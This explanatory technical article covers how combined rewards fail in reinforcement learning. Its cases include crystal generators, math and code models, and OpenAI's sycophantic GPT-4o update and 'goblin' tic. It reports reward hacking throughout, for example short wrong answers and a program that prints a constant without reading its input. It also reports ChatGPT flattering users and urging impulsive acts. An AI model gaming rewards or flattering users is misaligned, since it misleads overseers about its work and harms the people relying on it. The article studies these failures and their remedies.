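Each predictor learned from different molecules, so if the similarity thresholds are strict, no molecule may meet all of them. The team's program therefore tries many combinations, looking for the highest thresholds that still leave good molecules to find. It settled on 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Without the thresholds, the designs had excellent predicted properties but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With them, the designs shared a core structure with known inhibitors and included an approved drug. The drawback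 is that the thresholds would also exclude a truly new kind of drug.

### A crystal generator and five exploits

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, document in unusual detail how a reward went wrong. Their generator, OMatG, chooses a crystal's elements, the positions of its atoms and the shape of its repeating cell. They wanted it to produce new, stable compounds, and they needed six versions of the reward to get a usable one.

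The first version of the reward favored structures whose atoms barely moved when they settled under UMA, a learned energy model. The policy produced such structures, but their energies were implausible. The second version rewarded low formation energy, which measures how strongly a compound binds relative to its pure elements. Over 350 rounds, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. Fluorides bind strongly, but a strongly bound crystal is still unstable if its atoms could form something with lower energy. In both cases, the measurement could be perfectly accurate and still not capture what the team wanted.

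The third version therefore used the *energy above the hull*, $E_{\text{hull}}$, measured in electronvolts (eV) per atom. The hull is the lowest energy that the same atoms could reach as any mixture of known materials, so a crystal is less stable the further it lies above the hull. A crystal below the hull would be more stable than any of these mixtures, and the reward kept rising without limit as the predicted energy fell. The policy converged on a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds that UMA placed far below the hull. Prakash and colleagues blame both the energy model, which misjudged these compounds, and the reference data, which contained few competing materials for them. They clipped the reward at the hull, so crystals predicted to lie below it earned nothing extra.

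The policy then drifted to oxygen–fluorine compounds, where the reference data are also thin and a crystal can easily look stable for lack of competitors. The fluorine share rose from 12% to 60% despite a KL penalty on the choice of elements. The team then made the reward abstain whenever a crystal's elements had fewer than 12 reference materials on or very near the hull.

The fifth loophole arose because the reward abstains on structures it can't score. GRPO makes below-average structures less likely, but an abstention counts as exactly average, so training never discourages these structures. Their share rose from 19% to 58%, and nearly all the growth was in single elements. The policy took a known element, such as magnesium, and packed its atoms in a different arrangement.

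The energy model's predictions for these repackings were accurate. For one cell of 12 copper atoms, it put $E_{\text{hull}}$ at 0.007 eV per atom, and a physical calculation gave 0.003. The repackings also counted as unique and novel, because no reference structure had the same arrangement. They passed the team's own criteria and the public benchmark LeMat-GenBench, which counts structures that are metastable (within 0.1 eV of the hull), unique and novel. Renz and colleagues had exposed a similar weakness in molecule benchmarks with a program that gets near-perfect scores by inserting one carbon atom into a known molecule.

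Reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. A second generator, pretrained on a much larger dataset, produced no successful single-element structures before reinforcement learning and 104 per 1,000 outputs afterwards.

The last guard gives every single-element structure a stability score of −1. The final reward is

$$R = -1 + c\,(r_{\text{stab}} + r_{\text{new}} + 1) + 0.4\,r_{\text{div}},$$

where $r_{\text{stab}}$ is $-E_{\text{hull}}$, clipped to lie between −1 and 0, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is 1 for a unique and novel structure. The factor $c$ falls from 1 to 0 as a composition repeats within a group, and $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards variety across the batch. Structures more than 0.1 eV below the hull also get a stability score of −1, since the team treats such values as failures of the energy model.

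### How much the guards achieved

Each system below submitted 2,500 structures to the benchmark. Chemeleon2 is a rival generator with its own reward. The last column, calculated from the published shares, leaves out structures with fewer than 12 reference materials.

| Generator and reward | Metastable, unique and novel | Single elements among these | With enough reference materials |
|---|---|---|---|
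| OMatG before reinforcement learning | 336 (13.4%) | 2.1% | about 263 |
| OMatG, no single-element guard | 939 (37.6%) | 53.5% | about 344 |
| OMatG, penalty instead of abstention | 841 (33.6%) | 0.1% | about 811 |
| OMatG, final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 0.4% | about 871 |
| Chemeleon2, its own reward | 915 (36.6%) | 1.0% | about 843 |
| Chemeleon2, final OMatG reward | 1,093 (43.7%) | 0.0% | about 1,070 |

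Without the single-element guard, the benchmark score nearly tripled, but the number of well-supported successes rose by less than a third. The final reward more than tripled both. Its lead over Chemeleon2 is less impressive, because it shrinks from 223 structures to about 28 in the last column, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The best result in that column comes from using the new reward with Chemeleon2's generator.

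The benchmark also applies a stricter test, counting only fully stable structures. The final policy produced 7, no better than the original generator's 8. Choosing the best 2,500 of about 48,000 structures from the original generator gave 72. The reward's weighting may explain why the policy did not improve. Moving a structure from the edge of metastability down to the hull adds 0.1 to the reward, whereas being unique and novel adds up to 1, so the reward does little to encourage lowering the energy by the last tenth of an electronvolt.

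Whether a reward is safe can also depend on the generator. Chemeleon2's reward has no rule against single-element crystals, but this matters little for Chemeleon2, which seldom produces them. When Prakash and colleagues used the same reward to train OMatG, which chooses elements directly, single-element crystals made up 7.5% of the successes, or 4.1% when structures were relaxed before scoring.

### Checks by physics and in the laboratory

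All of those counts come from learned energy models, and UMA is used in both the reward and the benchmark. For an outside check, the team used density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a crystal's energy from an approximate treatment of its electrons. No comparable calculation exists for a chord progression or a film review. Among crystals with enough reference materials, DFT agreed with UMA about metastability in 63 of 67 cases, including 20 of 22 from the final policy. In one of those 20, both methods put a cobalt–holmium crystal over the limit, but UMA put it just over, at 0.101 eV, while DFT put it at 0.283 eV.

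DFT also agreed with UMA on 19 of 21 crystals with thin reference data, but this doesn't show that the crystals are stable. The DFT hull lacks the same competing materials as the original comparison, so even accurate energies can't establish stability until someone calculates the missing ones. DFT couldn't have exposed the repacked metals either, because their energies were mostly fine.

Drug designers also have physical methods, but generators can exploit the ones that need little compute. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, and *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a generator can inflate the score by adding long, floppy carbon chains that touch the protein in more places. The paper recommends cross-checking with more detailed simulations and retraining predictors on laboratory results. A laboratory test doesn't share the predictor's blind spots, but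 someone has to make the molecule first. When Renz and colleagues wrote, only a handful of studies had shown that generated compounds worked in a test tube.

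## Language models trained on a sum of separate rewards

A sum of rewards can fail even when every component is accurate. Models trained on mathematics problems with known answers give a clean test of this, because a few lines of code can check each answer and are almost always right, whereas checking a new crystal or drug takes physics calculations or laboratory work.

Li and colleagues, whose gating rule came up in the film example, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for a response of fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One test problem asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A copy trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The copy trained on both rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens and showed no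 working.

Both components score these responses correctly. The right answer is just over the length limit, so it receives only the correctness reward, while the 8-token answer receives only the brevity reward. The totals are equal, but the model can produce a short answer every time, whereas a long attempt sometimes ends in a wrong answer and receives nothing.

These components are fixed rules rather than learned judges, so a judge's training data can't explain the result. The result still applies to learned judges because the training algorithm receives only the scores. If a classifier and a reward model gave the same scores as the two rules, the policy would get the same updates.

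### When the easy behaviour wins

Li and colleagues analyse a policy that chooses between two behaviours on a single prompt. A third option earns nothing, and the policy soon stops choosing it. The easy behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, here given for brevity. The hard behaviour is an attempt to earn the primary reward, given for correctness. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a response earns both rewards, and let $\rho$ be the chance that a hard attempt otherwise succeeds at the primary task.

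| Behaviour | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Hard | $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ | $\eta$ |

With weights $w_P$ and $w_A$ on the primary and auxiliary rewards, the average totals are

$$\bar R_{\text{easy}} = w_P\,\eta + w_A, \qquad \bar R_{\text{hard}} = w_P\,[\eta + (1-\eta)\rho] + w_A\,\eta.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

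$$\bar R_{\text{easy}} - \bar R_{\text{hard}} = (1-\eta)\,(w_A - \rho\, w_P).$$

The easy behaviour therefore earns more whenever $w_A > \rho\, w_P$, for any $\eta$ below 1. This means the policy can earn more from the easy behaviour even if short correct answers are fairly common.

With equal weights, the easy behaviour earns more reward on average unless hard attempts always succeed. Suppose the designer sets the weights to 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, so that the easy behaviour earns 0.1. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the hard behaviour earns more, because $\rho\, w_P$ is 0.81. If $\rho$ is 0.05, it earns less, because $\rho\, w_P$ is only 0.045. The two behaviours earn the same when the success rate is one in nine. A large set of problems will usually include some with success rates above that threshold and some below it, and a weaker model will have more below it, so weights that are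 safe for one prompt or model can fail for another.

Few designers value brevity in a wrong answer. They want the shorter of two correct answers, but a weighted sum can't express that preference, because any positive weight on brevity also rewards short wrong answers. A policy that guesses quickly at a nearly hopeless problem is arguably just optimizing the reward it was given, and guessing would be the right choice if brevity really were worth a ninth as much as correctness.

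The condition is exact for plain policy-gradient training and for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does divide by it, which cancels the brevity weight in every group where no response is correct, and a hard problem produces many such groups. For example, in a group of two short and six long responses, all wrong, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives the short ones a reward of 0.1 and the long ones 0. Each short response then has an advantage of 1.73, and it would have the same advantage with a weight of 0.001.

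Li and colleagues calculated the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which the hard behaviour still wins, for groups of eight and no overlap between the two rewards:

| Success rate $\rho$ | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts mostly hard | GRPO, policy starts mostly easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
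| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO is more forgiving than the formula when the model usually succeeds and less forgiving when it usually fails. In the last cell, the easy behaviour prevailed at every ratio tested, down to one in a thousand.

These calculations follow the average update and describe where training ends up, but getting there can take a long time. With equal weights and $\rho = 0.9$, one GRPO policy moved towards the hard behaviour first, then needed about 10,000 updates to settle on the easy one, so the reward would have seemed to be working to anyone who stopped the run early.

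### What happened in training

Li and colleagues mainly measure pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. On about 1,500 held-out problems, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 0.634 after training on correctness alone, and its responses averaged 310 tokens. After training on an equally weighted sum of correctness and brevity, it scored 0.220, and its responses averaged 9 tokens.

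The untrained model had scored only 0.076, so by this measure training on the sum didn't make the model worse. That baseline is probably too low, though. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer.

In the programming experiments, the primary reward requires a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary reward requires it to run in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.459 before training. Training on the sum of the two rewards lowered it to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. Training on the sum also lowered the smaller model's pass@4, from 0.176 to 0.096. One of that model's programs ran fast by printing a constant without reading the input.

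Li and colleagues also tried a deliberately flawed auxiliary reward, a bonus for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the bonus, Qwen3-4B scored 0.616, close to its score without the bonus, but Qwen3-1.7B gave a negative answer to almost every problem and scored 0.040. The researchers tried bonus weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and a lower weight only delayed the collapse. The experiment shows how fragile weights are, though it doesn't test accurate judges, since the bonus was flawed by design.

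Larger models can fail this way too. For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on the equal sum with the same bonus was about as accurate as one trained only on correctness. Its accuracy then fell to 4%, compared with 71% for the correctness-only model.

### Two more cases of rising reward and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure with three rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B on equally weighted rewards for accuracy, formatting and length, each worth up to 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the formatting and length rewards must have risen by about 0.70 combined.

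Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% by the end. A designer who looked only at the average of the accuracy, formatting and length scores would have missed the drop, because that average rose from 46.0 to 75.4.

Yuan and colleagues explain that the policy doesn't recover because, once most responses are short, tidy and wrong, few groups contain a correct one for training to reinforce.

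Their other experiments use rewards that are closer to learned judges. In one, a model answers questions from retrieved passages, and automatic evaluators score the correctness of each answer and the quality of its citations. On a set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In another, a reward model scores helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Those three scores tend to rise and fall together, and all three improved under equal weights. A sum is therefore safer when its components agree. But the same reward model graded the finished models, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a shared blind spot.

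*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure in a four-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching. The agent's reward started from an F1 score, which measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The reward added a bonus for answer words that appear in the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

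From step 500 to step 1,000, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward rose to about 0.50. Verma says reward and accuracy diverged around step 1,302, but the book's timeline shows accuracy falling earlier. Verma suspected that responses were reaching the maximum length and doubled it, but the collapse happened again.

This case is more complicated than the brevity experiment. An answer can share many words with a passage that doesn't support it, so the bonus was probably inaccurate as well as badly combined with the other rewards, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

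### Normalising and reweighting

Most remedies keep every reward and change how the scores combine. Li and colleagues tested several on Qwen3-4B under the same conditions:

| Rule | Pass@4 with brevity | Average tokens with brevity | Pass@4 with negative-answer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
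| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

They also added a KL penalty to the equal sum. A weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and one a hundred times stronger left the model almost unchanged. A useful strength may exist in between, but they didn't look for one.

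GDPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately within a group before adding them. Suppose a group has two responses scored on two rewards, and the worse response earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two, so the policy learns more from a response that earns both.

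Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult American math competition, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Both methods made the responses much shorter, but only GDPO kept accuracy almost unchanged. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with three rewards, GDPO averaged 52.5%, far above GRPO's 37.5% but below the untrained model.

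The separately normalised rule that collapsed in the table is MO-GRPO, a close relative of GDPO. GDPO also rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch. This changes the size of the updates but not their direction, so GDPO might well have collapsed too, though Li and colleagues didn't test it. Their two-behaviour model may explain why the results differ. Separate normalisation can preserve the hard behaviour if the model usually succeeds and enough responses earn both rewards (more than 18% at $\rho = 0.9$). A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves far more room for correct solutions than a limit of 200.

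Normalising each reward separately can amplify noise, a problem that also came up with image generators. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that this gets worse during training, as the model masters some of the rewards. They weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward counts for less once all the responses score alike. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tool-calling tasks only slightly, from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO.

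Their training curves also show that the model learned to call the right tools within about 30 steps and learned the required format only afterwards. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will learn an auxiliary reward, such as the one for format, before the primary one.

Yuan and colleagues also adjust the weights during training, raising the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. This brought average accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 45.9% when the weight on accuracy was fixed at twice each of the others. Compliance with the format and length rules dropped from about 94% to 70%, which seems acceptable given the gain in accuracy. However, the method raises a lagging reward's weight whether or not that reward is worth increasing, so it would do the same for the negative-answer bonus if that lagged. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive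 weights don't validate the rewards.

### Constraints, transforms and bounds

An older idea is to stop rewarding a score once it is high enough. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) sets target levels for the component rewards and adjusts the weights to hold the scores there. Li and colleagues' version aims for half of the responses to be short. The brevity weight starts at 0.5 and falls whenever more than half are short. If every response is short, the weight reaches zero in 20 steps, and the model then trains on correctness alone.

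It collapsed anyway, probably for the reason Yuan and colleagues give, since the model had almost stopped writing long solutions by the time the weight reached zero. Its quick guesses were also right about 20% of the time, so the correctness reward kept reinforcing them. The original proposal chooses each target by finding where a higher score stops helping, but Li and colleagues simply set theirs at one half, so this isn't quite a fair test of it.

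The transform from Wang and colleagues, which makes a sum act like a logical "and", compares a reward model's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a response that is good enough:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reference was roughly the 85th percentile of 64 sampled responses for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness. Below the reference, $u$ rises almost linearly with the score. Above it, $u$ flattens, so the policy gains little by improving a response that is already good.

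This transform works for graded scores but has no effect on pass-or-fail rewards. In Li and colleagues' version, passing a test raises its transformed score from −2.13 to −0.13, a gain of 2 for either reward. The total is then a constant plus twice the number of passes, and GRPO's normalisation removes both the constant and the factor of two, so the result is the same as with the ordinary sum. The model's accuracy per attempt was 0.200 with the transform and 0.207 without it.

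Taking the lower of two pass-or-fail scores rewards an answer only if it passes both tests, and training with this rule also collapsed. A long correct solution earns nothing, so the model gets no credit for the skill it needs to learn first. The easiest way to pass both tests is a lucky guess.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) argues for bounded rewards. It uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm, so no reward can exceed 1. The bound limits what a policy can gain by pushing a learned judge to extreme scores, which helps against an error in one judge. It can't fix the brevity problem, because those rewards already lie between 0 and 1 and the easy behaviour dominates by being rewarded more often.

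### Gating

*Gating* pays a secondary reward only when the primary one has been earned. Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating. With a primary reward $R_P$, an auxiliary reward $R_A$ and a gating weight $\lambda$, the total is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the value they used in their main experiments, it compares with the other rules like this (the sum is halved to put it on the same scale):

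| Response | Equal sum | Lower of the two | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With gating, a short wrong answer gets no more reward than a long wrong one, and a long correct answer still gets some reward. In the two-behaviour model, gating leads the agent to the hard behaviour from any starting point, provided hard attempts sometimes succeed.

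In the brevity experiment, Qwen3-4B reached 0.581 pass@4 with gating and 0.220 with the equal sum. Correctness-only training scored 0.634, about five points higher than gating, but gating's responses were 44% shorter. On the programming task, gating matched correctness-only training and produced somewhat faster programs.

Gating did less well on Meta's Llama models. With a limit of 128 tokens, correctness-only training reached 77% accuracy on both model sizes, while gating reached 66% on the smaller model and 63% on the larger one. The constraint that failed on Qwen also kept accuracy above 60% on both. Some tasks need longer responses than the designer wants to allow, and on those tasks every method that shortens responses loses accuracy.

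Liu and colleagues tested a gated length reward in the same proportions on DeepSeek-R1-7B, which scored 55.4% on AIME before training. Gating raised GDPO's score from 53.1% to 57.7% and GRPO's from 50.2% to 53.3%. More responses exceeded the length limit with gating (12.3% instead of 0.2% with GDPO), but 85.6% had exceeded it before training. Lowering the weight on length steadily lengthened responses with gating, whereas halving it without gating had little effect.

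Verma gates the search agent's bonus and penalties smoothly:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,(\text{bonus} - \text{penalties}),$$

where $F$ is the F1 score. The multiplier $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, and that a version without the gate performed worse. The formula has an odd side effect, though. It switches off the penalties along with the bonus, so an agent that is going to be wrong loses nothing by searching a dozen times first.

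Gating also gives the model nothing to learn from if nearly every answer is wrong, because every reward is then near zero. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

### When the primary judge is learned

Every primary reward in Li and colleagues' experiments is a rule, either a comparison with the known answer or a set of unit tests. Many designers have no such rule, and their best measure of quality is a reward model. If they use gating, the whole reward depends on that model.

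Suppose a reward model for correctness has a blind spot and gives a confident wrong answer 0.99 and a careful right answer 0.45, while an accurate second judge gives them 0 and 1. An equal sum gives the wrong answer 0.99 and the right one 1.45, so the second judge's scores correct the first judge's error. Gating with $\lambda = 1$ gives the wrong answer 0.495 and the right one 0.45, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

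The gate stops the policy from collecting the auxiliary reward alone, but it also limits how much the auxiliary judge can lower the total. An output that fails the auxiliary judge still keeps $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its primary reward. In this example, the right answer earns the higher reward once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.2. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4 in the brevity experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, and accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, so a larger $\lambda$ may do little harm to accuracy. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, however, the rule approaches the lower of the two scores, and training on that collapsed.

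The designer also has to decide which judge goes first. To do this, Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and measuring how far it moves from the original, using the KL divergence per token. The reward that moves it least becomes the primary one. They reason that an exploit is usually something the original model almost never does, such as answering every problem with the same negative number, so learning it requires a big move. In their experiments, the auxiliary rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so correctness qualified as the primary reward every time.

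The test would fail when a judge's blind spot matches a habit the policy already has. In the two-behaviour model, a policy that has fully adopted a behaviour has moved by minus the logarithm of that behaviour's original probability. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 30% of its responses and gives unwelcome but accurate advice in 1%. A judge that overrates flattery would move it by 1.2 nats, and a judge that rewards the accurate advice would move it by 4.6. The test would select the flattery judge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small move doesn't guarantee a good reward.

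## Two reward signals that changed ChatGPT's behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of talking about goblins to a reward meant to give the chatbot a nerdy personality. Most of the evidence about both causes comes from OpenAI, which has published much less about its rewards than academic teams usually do about theirs.

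### An update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each ChatGPT update on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately.

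Users don't see the responses a model writes during training, so something has to predict how they would have clicked. This predictor is presumably a learned judge, though OpenAI hasn't described it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. It also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24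 hours.

### The tests and the testers

The new version had generally looked good on OpenAI's benchmarks for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It had also looked good in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

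The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained to earn those clicks will do well on a test that counts them. A held-out judge would have needed to measure something else, such as whether ChatGPT still told people when their plans were bad. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery and agreement, but the company's release process had no test for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

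Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the reporters' sources are right, the testers had identified the problem fairly precisely before the release.

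### How a useful reward can weaken another

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Nothing had to go wrong with the primary signal for this to happen. Suppose that its judge and a judge that predicts clicks give these scores, which are invented, and that the click judge has a weight of 0.5:

| Response | Primary judge | Click judge | Total |
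|---|---|---|---|
| Candid view of a bad business plan | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Flattering view of the same plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Working computer code | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Broken code that looks tidy | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The primary judge alone favours the candid view of the business plan, but it also slightly favours the broken code. Adding the click judge corrects the mistake about code, because people click thumbs-down when a program doesn't run, but it also reverses the ranking of the two views of the plan. If users ask for code much more often than for opinions on their plans, most responses get better, and a test that averages over all responses will show an improvement.

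In this example, a smaller weight on the click judge would have worked. Any weight above 0.03 corrects the code ranking, and the reward starts to favour flattery only above 0.33. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

Normalisation can also weaken a primary signal. If the training algorithm divides the total reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, each new source of variation shrinks the effect of the existing ones. If the weighted click scores are independent of the primary scores and have the same standard deviation, a given lead in primary score has 71% of the effect it had before the click scores were added. If their standard deviation is twice as large, it has 45%. OpenAI hasn't said whether it normalised rewards this way.

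The click judge may well have predicted clicks accurately. If so, the fault was in the weighted sum, which gave momentary approval too much weight, much as the brevity reward rewarded short answers too much.

However, this explanation has a problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. So either the primary signal wasn't limiting sycophancy very well before April, or something had already weakened it.

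It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from 29 April, describes this feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. Three days later, OpenAI called the feedback an additional reward signal in this update. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of data that OpenAI had been collecting for a couple of years. OpenAI's two statements could both be true if it had earlier used the clicks in another part of training.

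### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

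These promises are mostly about why a flattering model was released and much less about the reward. None of them rules out training on clicks or limits how much weight clicks can have. OpenAI came closest in its first statement, where it committed to revise how it uses feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

That would help only if OpenAI can measure long-term satisfaction without repeating the mistake. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejected time spent as a measure of success, but said the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw, did well on daily returns, so a reward or release test based on them could have favoured it.

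Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so its reward can't explain all of these cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

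### The goblins

The second incident was much less serious but took much longer to explain. ChatGPT let users choose among personalities, such as Friendly, Quirky and Nerdy. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained the model with a reward designed to encourage this personality.

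The first clear signs that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often appeared in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

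ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became hard to miss with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user complained of seeing the word in almost every conversation and quoted ChatGPT's warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI investigated again and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

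This pointed to Nerdy, but its reward was not necessarily the cause. Nerdy's prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

### Auditing the reward by comparing outputs

To find out whether a reward was responsible, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning. In outline, the audit works like this:

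1. Take several outputs that the model wrote for the same task.
2. Separate those that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that don't.
3. Compare the scores that each reward signal gave to the two groups.
4. Repeat this across datasets and look for a signal that consistently favours the first group.

For reward signal $i$ and task $x$, the quantity of interest is the uplift

$$U_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid x, \text{creature word}] - \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid x, \text{no creature word}].$$

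Comparing outputs to the same task matters because a reward might give high scores to all answers about fantasy games, which mention more goblins. The signals also need to be examined separately, since a preference in one can disappear into the total. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored outputs with creature words higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets.

If the words didn't affect the reward, the figure should be about 50%, but how surprising 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. It could be 16 out of 21, and a result at least that high would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. It could also be 160 out of 210, which would almost never happen by chance. OpenAI also compared an unstated number of reward signals, and the more it compared, the more likely one was to stand out by luck. Still, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the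 signal that stood out belonged to the personality that was already producing most of the goblin mentions.

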